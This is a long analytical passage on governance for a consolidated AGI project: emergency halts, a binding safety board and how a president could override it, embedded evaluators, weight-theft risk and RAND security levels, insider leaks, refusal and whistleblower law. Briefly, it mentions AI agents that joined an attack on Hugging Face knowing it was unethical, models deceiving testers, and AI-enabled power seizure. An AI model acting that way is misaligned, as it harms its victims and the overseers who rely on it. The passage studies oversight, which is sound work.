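Suppose real attacks happen on one day in 1,000 and always set off the alarm, which also goes off falsely on one in 100 of the other days. About 9% of alarms are then genuine. If a mistaken halt does a thousandth as much harm as an unstopped attack, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.1%, so one person should stop the model at once. But if the proposed response is to release an untested model, and doing so by mistake would be as harmful as the attack, the project should wait, because the alarm would have to be more than 50% likely to be genuine.

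Supporters of letting one person alone decide to proceed can reply that delay might be catastrophic. A rival could be about to deploy a dangerous system, or an AI-run cyberattack could shut down power grids within minutes, with the project's newest model as the only defence. If waiting did 100 times as much harm as a mistaken deployment, even a 1% chance of a real attack would justify acting immediately, so the alarm with a 9% chance of being real would too.

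A race between developers is unlikely to meet this condition. Even if a rival were only two weeks behind, several people would have time to meet and vote. A fast cyberattack is more likely to meet it, but the project could prepare by agreeing in advance on narrow defensive measures, such as isolating a network, that a single duty officer could order. Eisenhower's advance permissions are a reason to give these measures strict limits and an expiry date. The project could also make delay less dangerous by keeping backup systems that would survive the first hours of an attack, much as submarines allow a president to wait.

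Letting an AI system decide would be even faster, but it would bring back the worst feature of Furtherance, which allowed a drastic response that nobody had to approve at the time. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Dumbacher, who worked on the American commitment.

If a project gives its leader an emergency power to proceed, somebody else should decide whether there is an emergency. Otherwise the leader could escape the normal rules by declaring one, just as a president can decide there is no time to consult NATO. Markey and Lieu's bill requires two other officials to confirm that an attack has occurred. An AI project could give that job to a few duty officers in different countries, any two of whom could confirm an emergency within minutes. The leader should not be able to dismiss them.

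## A safety board and the leaders who could overrule it

An American president can order a nuclear strike that every adviser opposes, because none of them has a veto. An AGI project could give its safety authority a veto, for example by setting up a board with the legal power to forbid training and deployment. Hastings-Woodhouse has published the most detailed design for such a board, for a project that the US government would run without allies. The design is meant to make centralised AI development less dangerous if the government goes ahead with it, and Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't argue that the government should.

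### How the board would work

Congress would create the board by statute and make its decisions binding. Its members would be civilians who understood catastrophic AI risks, and they would have the same access to data centres, documents and staff as the project's on-site contractors. They would mostly leave small experiments alone and concentrate on the project's largest model, which would need their approval at several checkpoints:

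1. before the main training run starts
2. after that run, before the further training that adds skills and safety features
3. before anyone in the project uses the model, for example to speed up research
4. whenever the project wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Nuclear regulators already ask for something similar. A reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no comparable method, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A board that followed its own rules would therefore probably have to pause the project, perhaps for a long time.

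A supermajority of the board would have to accept each safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how large the board or the supermajority should be. If four of five members must agree and each judges a model correctly 84% of the time, as in the earlier examples, a safe model would pass any one checkpoint 82% of the time and four in a row 44% of the time. With a simple majority, it would pass all four 88% of the time. Under the four-of-five rule, an unsafe model would have a 0.3% chance of passing a checkpoint on one attempt and a 1.4% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

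Stopping training would be much easier, since any member of the technical staff could trigger a short halt. A credible concern would reach the board within hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by the project's progress, but could not order training to continue.

### Routes to an override

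A president who wanted training to continue would have to override the board. The president could attempt this in at least six ways, and an international treaty would make some of them harder.

| Route | In a US government project | In a project under an international treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss members | The president replaces opponents with supporters | Largely closed if each state appoints a member and cannot remove anyone else's |
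| Change the statute | Congress reduces the board's powers | The host state cannot rewrite the treaty alone, but it can pass a conflicting law or withdraw |
| Cut funds | Congress or the White House starves the board of money | Closed if other members can cover the cost |
| Invoke emergency powers | The president moves chips or companies beyond the board's reach | Open to the host state |
| Order staff directly | The president tells the operators to proceed | Forbidden, but the host state's police control the site |
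| Call a safety question strategic | The president takes the decision away from the board | Closed on paper if an international panel settles such disputes |

Some of these routes would fail if the project had to stop whenever the board could not decide. Suppose three members favour a launch, two oppose it, and the law requires four votes however many members are in office. The president would gain nothing by dismissing the two opponents and leaving their seats empty. If the law required only four-fifths of the members in office, the same dismissals would turn a failed vote into a unanimous one. Cutting off all the board's money would also fail, because the board could then approve nothing. A more careful president might keep paying the members but not their auditors, so that the members had to accept safety cases on trust.

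Emergency powers are harder to guard against. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might create the project by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government control the distribution of supplies and require companies to accept defence contracts. Lawyers disagree about whether the act permits this. But if a president could use it to move the country's chips into a supervised project, the president might also be able to use it to move some of them to an unsupervised one.

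The last route would be tempting because it would look like an ordinary dispute over who is in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to the government, partly to stop the board from becoming too powerful, but admits that there is no sharp line between the two. If the government wanted to use a model to forecast a rival's behaviour, the board could check how often the model made things up, but whether the rival would find the forecasting threatening is not a technical question. A president who wanted to use an unapproved model against a cyberattack could call this a matter of national defence, and the board could reply that the model was just as unsafe whatever its purpose. The project would need somebody to settle the argument, preferably somebody the president could not dismiss.

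A president might also win the board's consent by exaggerating a rival's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that much of their haste had come from inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who assess rivals from those who build the AI, so that the builders could not inflate the threat. But the assessors might work in the Defense Department, under a secretary the president appoints.

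A treaty would give the other members a right to object to an override, but it would do little to stop a determined host state. In American courts, a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty. Presidents have also left treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty limiting missile defences. The project could make its staff international civil servants with a duty to ignore orders from any one government, but those in the United States would still be within reach of American police. Placing some of the chips abroad might protect the project better. If half were abroad, an American override would reach only the half in the United States, though that would be more than enough to run a finished model.

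### Two nuclear regulators

Hastings-Woodhouse bases the board partly on two American agencies. One is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The department has to let them into its facilities and respond to their recommendations, but it can reject them, so a president who disagreed with this board would not need to override it.

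The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners set binding safety rules for civilian reactors, and its staff of nearly 3,000 oversees the country's 54 nuclear power plants. This power makes it the better model for a board that can forbid things, but events since 2025 have weakened its independence.

On 13 June 2025 the White House fired one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in a brief email that gave no reason, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson's term ran until 2029, and he said President Trump had removed him without cause and contrary to law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). He was the first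 commissioner fired since the agency began in 1975. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes that an executive order had recently criticised the commission for failing to approve new reactors. An AGI board that kept rejecting safety cases would attract the same complaint.

A year later, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on a similar dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. It held by six votes to three that Congress could not stop the president from firing the agency's commissioners at will. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone else who uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the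 members of dozens of similar agencies can probably no longer count on legal protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is very likely one of these agencies, since the court treated making binding rules as an executive power.

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote nine months before the ruling and proposed no rule on dismissing board members. A rule protecting them from dismissal might not survive now. The court found executive power in consumer protection, so it would probably also find it in the control of a government AI programme. This is not certain, because the court did not fully define executive power and its examples concerned agencies that regulate private parties, whereas the AGI board would mainly supervise the government's own project. On the same day, the court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection because of that institution's "distinct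 historical tradition", which a new AI board would lack.

A safety board that only gave advice might still be able to protect its members from being fired, because it would have little executive power, but the president could ignore it. Giving the board a binding veto would let it stop the president's project, but the president could then probably fire its members.

Congress could also protect a board's decisions through voting rules. The Congressional Research Service points out that it could require a quorum or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. The Senate could then refuse to confirm replacements it distrusted. These requirements can slow an agency or stop it from acting, which is a serious drawback for one that has to issue rules or bring lawsuits, but much less of a problem for a board whose main job is to withhold permission. The statute would also need to keep an existing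 pause in force if the board lost its quorum, and to stop the president from filling the seats with temporary appointees.

None of this would help if the president dismissed the people who carry out the board's decisions. The court left open whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officials whom somebody else appointed. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, one of these officials might be the designated colleague who stops a training run. A president who could replace that person might be able to ignore the board's vote.

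A president could also shape the board through appointments, without firing anyone, because experts disagree far more about AI than about reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas were more worried. A president who chose members for their general research record could therefore appoint a distinguished board that approved almost everything.

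### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Nobody outside OpenAI's board could dismiss its members in 2023, so they were better protected from dismissal than American regulators are now. The board controlled the non-profit that governed the company, and it had no legal duty to put investors' profits first. On Friday 17 November, four of its six members removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave few details.

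Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced it would hire him to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. By late Tuesday Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four members who had removed him were leaving the board.

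The board depended on Microsoft's computers as well as on the staff. Microsoft's offer was especially damaging because it let the employees leave together and carry on with the same work. A mass resignation would then have mainly harmed OpenAI, whereas before the offer the employees would also have lost a great deal.

The episode is weaker evidence about a board's power to halt a model. A new chief executive needs hundreds of people to keep working, whereas one person with the right access can stop a training run. Employees who walked out in protest would only make the run harder to restart. But a year-long pause would require the staff to accept it and to refuse anyone who offered them a way around it.

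A worldwide monopoly would help the board here, because there would be no rival company for the staff to join. But a government could still hire them. In a US project, the president might invite the director and senior engineers to continue their work under another department, with public money and government chips. In an international project, the host state could make a similar offer.

### Embedded evaluators

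In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies called for controlling the pace of AI development and proposed, as a first step, that outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators can investigate and publish but, unlike the board, cannot forbid anything.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can make them remove some sensitive findings.

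Anthropic used its right to remove material within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers about the removal. METR also disagreed with the company publicly. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on this disagreement.

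OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, are fairly restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI approves the evaluators and decides whether to grant any further access they request. The evaluators will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about it. A safety board would want to know about such a model, because internal use is one of Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints.

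Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and can publicly explain the limits on their work. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise in September to give them the same access as employees.

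Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A bad report can put pressure on a company because customers can switch to a competitor and regulators can intervene. A single project's customers would have no competitor to switch to, and the governments that regulated it would also own it. Anthropic's reason for removing evidence would be weaker in a project without rivals, but the governments would probably have military secrets to protect.

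An international project could give evaluators more influence by sending their full findings to every member government before each checkpoint vote. A government that learned of a serious danger in time could vote against the next step, or withhold the permission the project's chips needed to keep running. Transluce's arrangement is similar on a smaller scale, as its complete report will go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation.

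## Staff who could leak the weights, refuse or speak out

Evaluators and safety boards often learn of a danger only because somebody working on the model tells them. The same person may also be able to copy the model. An engineer who thought an AGI project was going badly wrong could do four things:

- refuse to do the work, or resign
- report the problem inside the project
- disclose information about it outside, for example to a regulator, a parliament or a newspaper
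- release the weights, or hand them to somebody else.

An engineer who refuses to do the work slows the project until managers find a replacement. Reporting and disclosure don't stop anything by themselves, but they inform people who may be able to act. In any of these cases, the project can usually resume if the engineer turns out to be wrong. Releasing the weights gives the model's abilities to people the project doesn't control, and nobody can undo the release.

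Staff who speak out can also leak technical knowledge. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that the know-how behind an AI system is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can convey some of it. An engineer who told a reporter exactly how a dangerous model became capable might be teaching others to build one. The engineer could usually warn that the model had failed a safety test without giving that detail.

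### Who can take the weights

The simplest way to prevent a leak is to give fewer people access to the weights. Sella Nevo, who led a study of the problem at the research organisation RAND, told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that most work in the laboratories would not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. Researchers can query the model through software that never shows them the weights.

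A project can also require two people to approve anything that would expose the weights. The US National Security Agency introduced such a rule for high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, disclosed its secret surveillance programmes in 2013.

To see how these measures combine, suppose each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance per year of being willing to steal the weights, out of conviction, for money or under threat.

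| People with access | Chance of a theft if one person is enough | Chance if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 300 | 26% | 4% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |

The last column assumes that two willing people would always find each other. But someone looking for an accomplice might ask a colleague who then reports them, and software could choose the second approver at random. An intelligence service that had recruited two people, however, could easily put them in touch.

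A third measure is to slow copying. If the hardware let only one megabyte per second leave the storage system, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. Some experts consulted by RAND (2024) considered this extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

RAND's study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels that the industry now uses as a common scale. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

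| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limited access to sensitive files, with a log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal staff | Software that hinders copying, and approval by several people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, and occasional tests of employees' integrity |
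| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervised access for everyone |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels that tries to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Some of the experts insisted on cutting the number of people with authorised access to the weights to "the low tens", while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

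### Security at the laboratories in 2026

Frontier companies are at roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. That should protect them against a disgruntled employee but not against a state, which can recruit an employee. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its more dangerous models was also meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company, for instance by compromising an insider.

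Recent incidents suggest that even SL3 may be too generous a rating. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day the company began a limited release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the case shows that people who are not on a company's payroll can also let others in. RAND counts at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model leaked permanently. The models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, apparently leaked after the developers had shared copies with outsiders.

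In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors say, hid a recorder in an executive conference room. He was charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He also allegedly used an AI tool meant for staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The allegations are unproven and do not involve the theft of weights.

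Five people familiar with OpenAI told reporters that staff had been warning its leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the details of many unrelated projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. One source said it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

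Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A project without rivals would have less reason to put speed ahead of security, which is one of the better arguments for consolidation.

### Three laboratories of 100 or one project of 1,000

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that a merger could make theft either easier or harder. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money for doing so, and probably a government's help. But some kinds of exposure grow with the number of people and buildings. Hadshar later gave the example of a government merging three laboratories with 100 employees each. If it then added resources to beat China, the project might have 1,000 employees instead of 300.

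If everyone had access and one thief were enough, the chance of a theft in the table above would rise from 26% to 63%. A critic objected that a fair comparison holds total resources fixed. The merged project would then also have 300 people, and its security team would need to check one set of software instead of three.

The more important reply is that the risk of theft depends on how many people can take the weights, and a large project can limit that number. If 30 people at each of the three laboratories could take them, 90 people would have access and the chance of a theft would be 8.6%. In a project of 1,000 that limited access to 30 people, the chance would be 3%. Separate laboratories are also only as secure as the weakest of them, at least if their models are about equally capable.

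These figures are based on the assumption that a merger would not change how willing people are to steal the weights. It might, because a monopoly would be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expect that it could provoke earlier and more serious attacks, before the project had finished building its defences. They conclude that a merger is more likely to keep the weights from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive. A theft would also do more damage, because it would end the monopoly on which the project's whole plan depends, whereas a thief who took one of several companies' similar models would become another competitor.

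Vetting would help, but a project might struggle to do it thoroughly. AI Frontiers notes that standard US government background checks can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. An international project would also have to trust other members' checks.

### Fuchs and Hall

Supporters of consolidation have in mind something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It was a single, secret, well-funded organisation with no domestic competitor. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and investigated their backgrounds. Its Los Alamos site did not appear on maps, and officials monitored residents' contact with the outside world.

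At least four people at Los Alamos still spied for the Soviet Union. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in the 1930s. He began passing on secrets from the British bomb programme in 1941 and arrived at Los Alamos with a British team in 1944. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that it had vetted him. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which works by crushing a ball of plutonium with explosives.

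Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets on his own while on leave in New York in late 1944. He and Klaus Fuchs, another spy at Los Alamos, didn't know about each other, and having two sources helped Soviet scientists check that the information was genuine. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

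Fuchs and Hall took knowledge that no lock on the bombs could have protected. It was closer to an AI laboratory's know-how than to its weights, and they could carry much of it in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing up such knowledge so that few people have all of it, as the main defence. General Groves wanted this at Los Alamos too, but Oppenheimer insisted that scientists there needed to discuss one another's problems. Stricter limits might have kept some secrets from Hall, but they would have done less to stop Fuchs, who worked on the explosives problem himself.

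### Could such a leak be right?

Hall explained his motive in the 1990s, after the US government published decoded Soviet cables that identified him. He had thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous, particularly if a depression followed the war. He also had left-wing sympathies, so this may not have been his only reason. But someone with no loyalty to any foreign government could have the same fear about an AGI monopoly. Consolidation would end the race between companies, which is one cause of careless security, but it would also create a new motive for deliberate leaks.

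In Hall's favour, a state with the only nuclear weapons can threaten everyone else without fear of retaliation. The worry had some basis, since in August 1950 the US Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, although the government disowned the speech. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which many people credit to the fear of retaliation.

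But the United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years after the war and did not use it again. The Soviet test that ended the monopoly prompted Truman to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Hall had also strengthened Stalin's dictatorship, and he later admitted he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state. Nobody had given him the right to take that risk for everyone else, and most of his colleagues, who knew much the same facts, did not take it.

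The Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a bomb within a few years anyway, so the leak mainly brought the date forward, and it is hard to say whether that made the world safer. A leak of AGI weights would be harder to defend. The Soviets still needed years to produce plutonium and build the bomb, whereas a state with the weights would need only chips, which it might already own. The leaker also couldn't be sure that the weights would stay with the first recipient. The unilateralist's curse applies too. If each of 1,000 well-meaning people with access had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that a leak would help, at least one almost certainly would.

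The case for leaking the weights is strongest when the project's director is using the model to seize power and nobody else has a comparable model. Even then, an engineer could start by giving the member governments evidence. If those governments could shut down the data centres or withhold permission for the chips to run, evidence would be enough to stop the director, and it would not give anyone else the model. Leaking the weights might be the only remedy left if the governments were powerless or part of the plot, but it would work only if the recipients had enough chips and time to catch up with a director who already had both.

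### Rotblat and Szilard

Joseph Rotblat, who also came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, resigned. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and in late 1944 he learned that Germany had apparently given up trying to build one. He left soon afterwards, having agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets. The project lost one physicist, but his colleagues didn't know why he had left, so his resignation gave them no reason to reconsider their own work, and they tested a bomb in July 1945.

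On 17 July 1945, the day after that test, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, but Groves held on to it until 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the army classified it as secret.

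Rotblat and Szilard followed the rules and had almost no effect on the project, while Fuchs and Hall helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner by breaking them. Staff who compared the results would have learned that dissent worked only if it was illegal. Staff at an AGI project would learn the same thing if their internal warnings had no effect.

### When refusal stops an order

Rotblat's refusal failed because the project could do without him. Refusal is much more powerful when an order depends on many people. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor of Germany. Officials refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers across the country went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the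 Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

An operation can go ahead even when a commander refuses to take part. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, his troops took part in the crackdown, and a military court later sent him to prison.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the work with other companies. If only Google had been able to do the work, the protest might have ended it. Employees of a single AGI project would therefore have more power to stop work they objected to, as long as the project still needed them.

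Suppose a director gives an order that requires 60 of the project's 100 engineers, and each engineer independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The director would find enough willing engineers only 3% of the time. If AI systems did most of the work and the order needed just five engineers, the director would almost always find them, even though each engineer would be just as likely to refuse.

In practice, people's decisions to refuse also influence one another. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups observes that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions partly because they expect other soldiers to do so. Anyone trying to seize power must therefore convince many people at once that enough others will go along. Replacing most of these people with AI systems that obey the director would remove this obstacle, along with the people most likely to warn outsiders.

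AI systems could in principle take over from staff in refusing bad orders, but many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway. A project that relied on AI agents for this would need to test their willingness to refuse as carefully as their other abilities. It would also have to treat any agent with access to the weights as a possible leaker.

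### Dissent channels

Most employees who see a problem would rather report it than resign or go to the press. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only pass a concern to leaders, who may ignore it, from those that require a decision on it. Szilard had at best the first kind for his petition, and OpenAI's employees seem to have had much the same experience with their security warnings.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three reviews technical disagreements. Ideally, its members understand the subject and don't manage the person who raised the disagreement. That person can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process for a government AGI project, with auditors on the panel. A representative could argue the employee's case to keep them anonymous. Anonymity matters because people in existing agencies have often kept quiet for fear of retaliation, and some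 who spoke up suffered it.

A panel may be too slow for a danger that emerges during training. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send vital intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

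A right to refuse unsafe work would add some protection. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that lets workers refuse a task if they reasonably fear it could kill or seriously injure them. An engineer who thought a model endangered the public would need a broader rule. Even then, the right would cover only the engineer's own work, unlike the right to pause a training run.

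### Whistleblower law in 2026

Legal protection depends heavily on how sure an employee must be of the danger. US law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That standard fits a known defect, such as a cracked reactor vessel, better than the risks of an AI model. An engineer might think there was a 5% chance that a model was hiding dangerous abilities, without being able to say what it would do or when. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, a test the engineer would easily pass.

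A legal test based only on belief cannot separate a whistleblower from a well-meaning leaker. Theodore Hall, who gave Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, might have passed such a test, because he could have argued that ending the American monopoly would make nuclear war less likely. The law also has to limit what people may disclose and to whom.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority to deal with it. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest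 developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it does not protect disclosures to the press. An engineer in another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect reports of rule-breaking.

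Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report dangers to the public or security lapses that could let somebody steal the technology. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. The complaints about OpenAI's security are the sort of report the bill is meant to protect. Like the nuclear bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

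European Union law is broader. Its whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. Whistleblowers can go straight to a regulator, and they can go public if the regulator does nothing within about three months, or immediately if the public is in imminent danger. Three months is a long time in AI development, so the exception for imminent danger may matter more than the usual procedure.

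### What secrecy would do to these protections

An international AGI project would probably classify much of its work, and these laws were mostly not written for classified information. An engineer who sent classified test results to California's attorney general could face prosecution. The EU directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws. In the United States, employees can generally take concerns about classified matters to an inspector general and, through set procedures, to certain committees of Congress. But the law protecting contractors exempts the intelligence agencies, so contractors could lose that protection if the project were put under one of them. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that nobody has tested whether existing protections cover using a dissent channel.

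A treaty could create another gap in whistleblower protection, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Employees of CERN, the physics laboratory, take employment disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization instead of a Swiss or French court. Staff of an AGI project with similar immunity might have only the whistleblower rights that the member states wrote into its rules. If a contractor did the work, its employees might keep their rights under national law, but these would differ between sites.

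In a project founded by several countries, divided loyalties would make the problem worse. A Dutch engineer might learn that an American manager had concealed a failed safety test. Telling the Dutch government could be a crime under American secrecy law, even though the Netherlands was a founding member and had a vote on deploying the model. The founding treaty should therefore state that the safety evidence belongs to all the founders, and that any employee may take it to any of them. It could also create an inspector whom no single government could dismiss, and whose staff would be cleared to read everything except the weights.

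### Keeping the refuser and stopping the leaker

Staff who refuse to work on a model need legal protection, but laws are a weak defence against leakers like Fuchs or Hall, who expected severe punishment if caught. Restricting access to the weights stops leakers and barely hinders those who refuse, because an engineer does not need to copy a model to refuse to work on it or to report that it failed a test. A project could let 30 people handle the weights, always in pairs, while several hundred saw the safety results and could take them to the inspector.

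Know-how is harder to separate from warnings, because an employee may be unable to explain why a training method is dangerous without explaining the method. Compartmentalisation also means that fewer people understand enough to notice that something is wrong. The project could let staff tell the inspector everything but tell outsiders only the conclusion, such as that a model had deceived its testers. Outsiders would then have to trust the inspector, which is a good reason to draw the inspector's staff from several countries.

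Monitoring creates a similar conflict, because a system that flags employees who read files unrelated to their jobs may identify a spy or someone collecting evidence of misconduct. The director should not control what happens to those alerts. A security team could watch every attempt to move the weights, and the inspector's office could run the reporting channel on separate computers and keep its own records.

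The hardest conflict is over how many people the project employs. If AI systems did most of the work, very few people would be able to leak the weights or to refuse. Security experts might welcome this for the same reason as someone hoping to seize power. To reduce the danger, a project could require most of the people responsible for testing, security and operations to sign off on a major deployment, without letting any of them copy the model. It would have to keep enough of them employed for their approval to be a real check, even after AI systems could do their jobs more cheaply.

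## Counting decision points in one project and in many

Restricting access to the weights reduces the number of staff who could leak them, but a single project would still have a director, host states and a powerful government behind it. Separate laboratories also have chief executives, staff and a government. Anyone comparing the two arrangements has to count all of these actors in each.

Sotos (2017) made a similar count in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilisation would survive if many of its members could each destroy it. His model has two inputs, the number of parties with the means and the chance per year that each will use them. That chance covers every reason for acting, including hatred, folly, mental illness and badly designed equipment, so it is broader than the chance in the unilateralist's curse, which covers only honest misjudgement.

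### The method

Comparing one AGI project with many laboratories takes a few more steps because the parties differ and shared rules bind some of them.

1. Fix the act. The people who could publish a model's weights may not be the people who could start a training run.
2. List everyone who passes the three tests for that act: means, independence and speed.
3. Group the parties that a threshold rule binds. Nine founders who need six key shares to decrypt a model make one entry, and its chance is the chance that six of them would agree to misuse it.
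4. Estimate each entry's chance per year.
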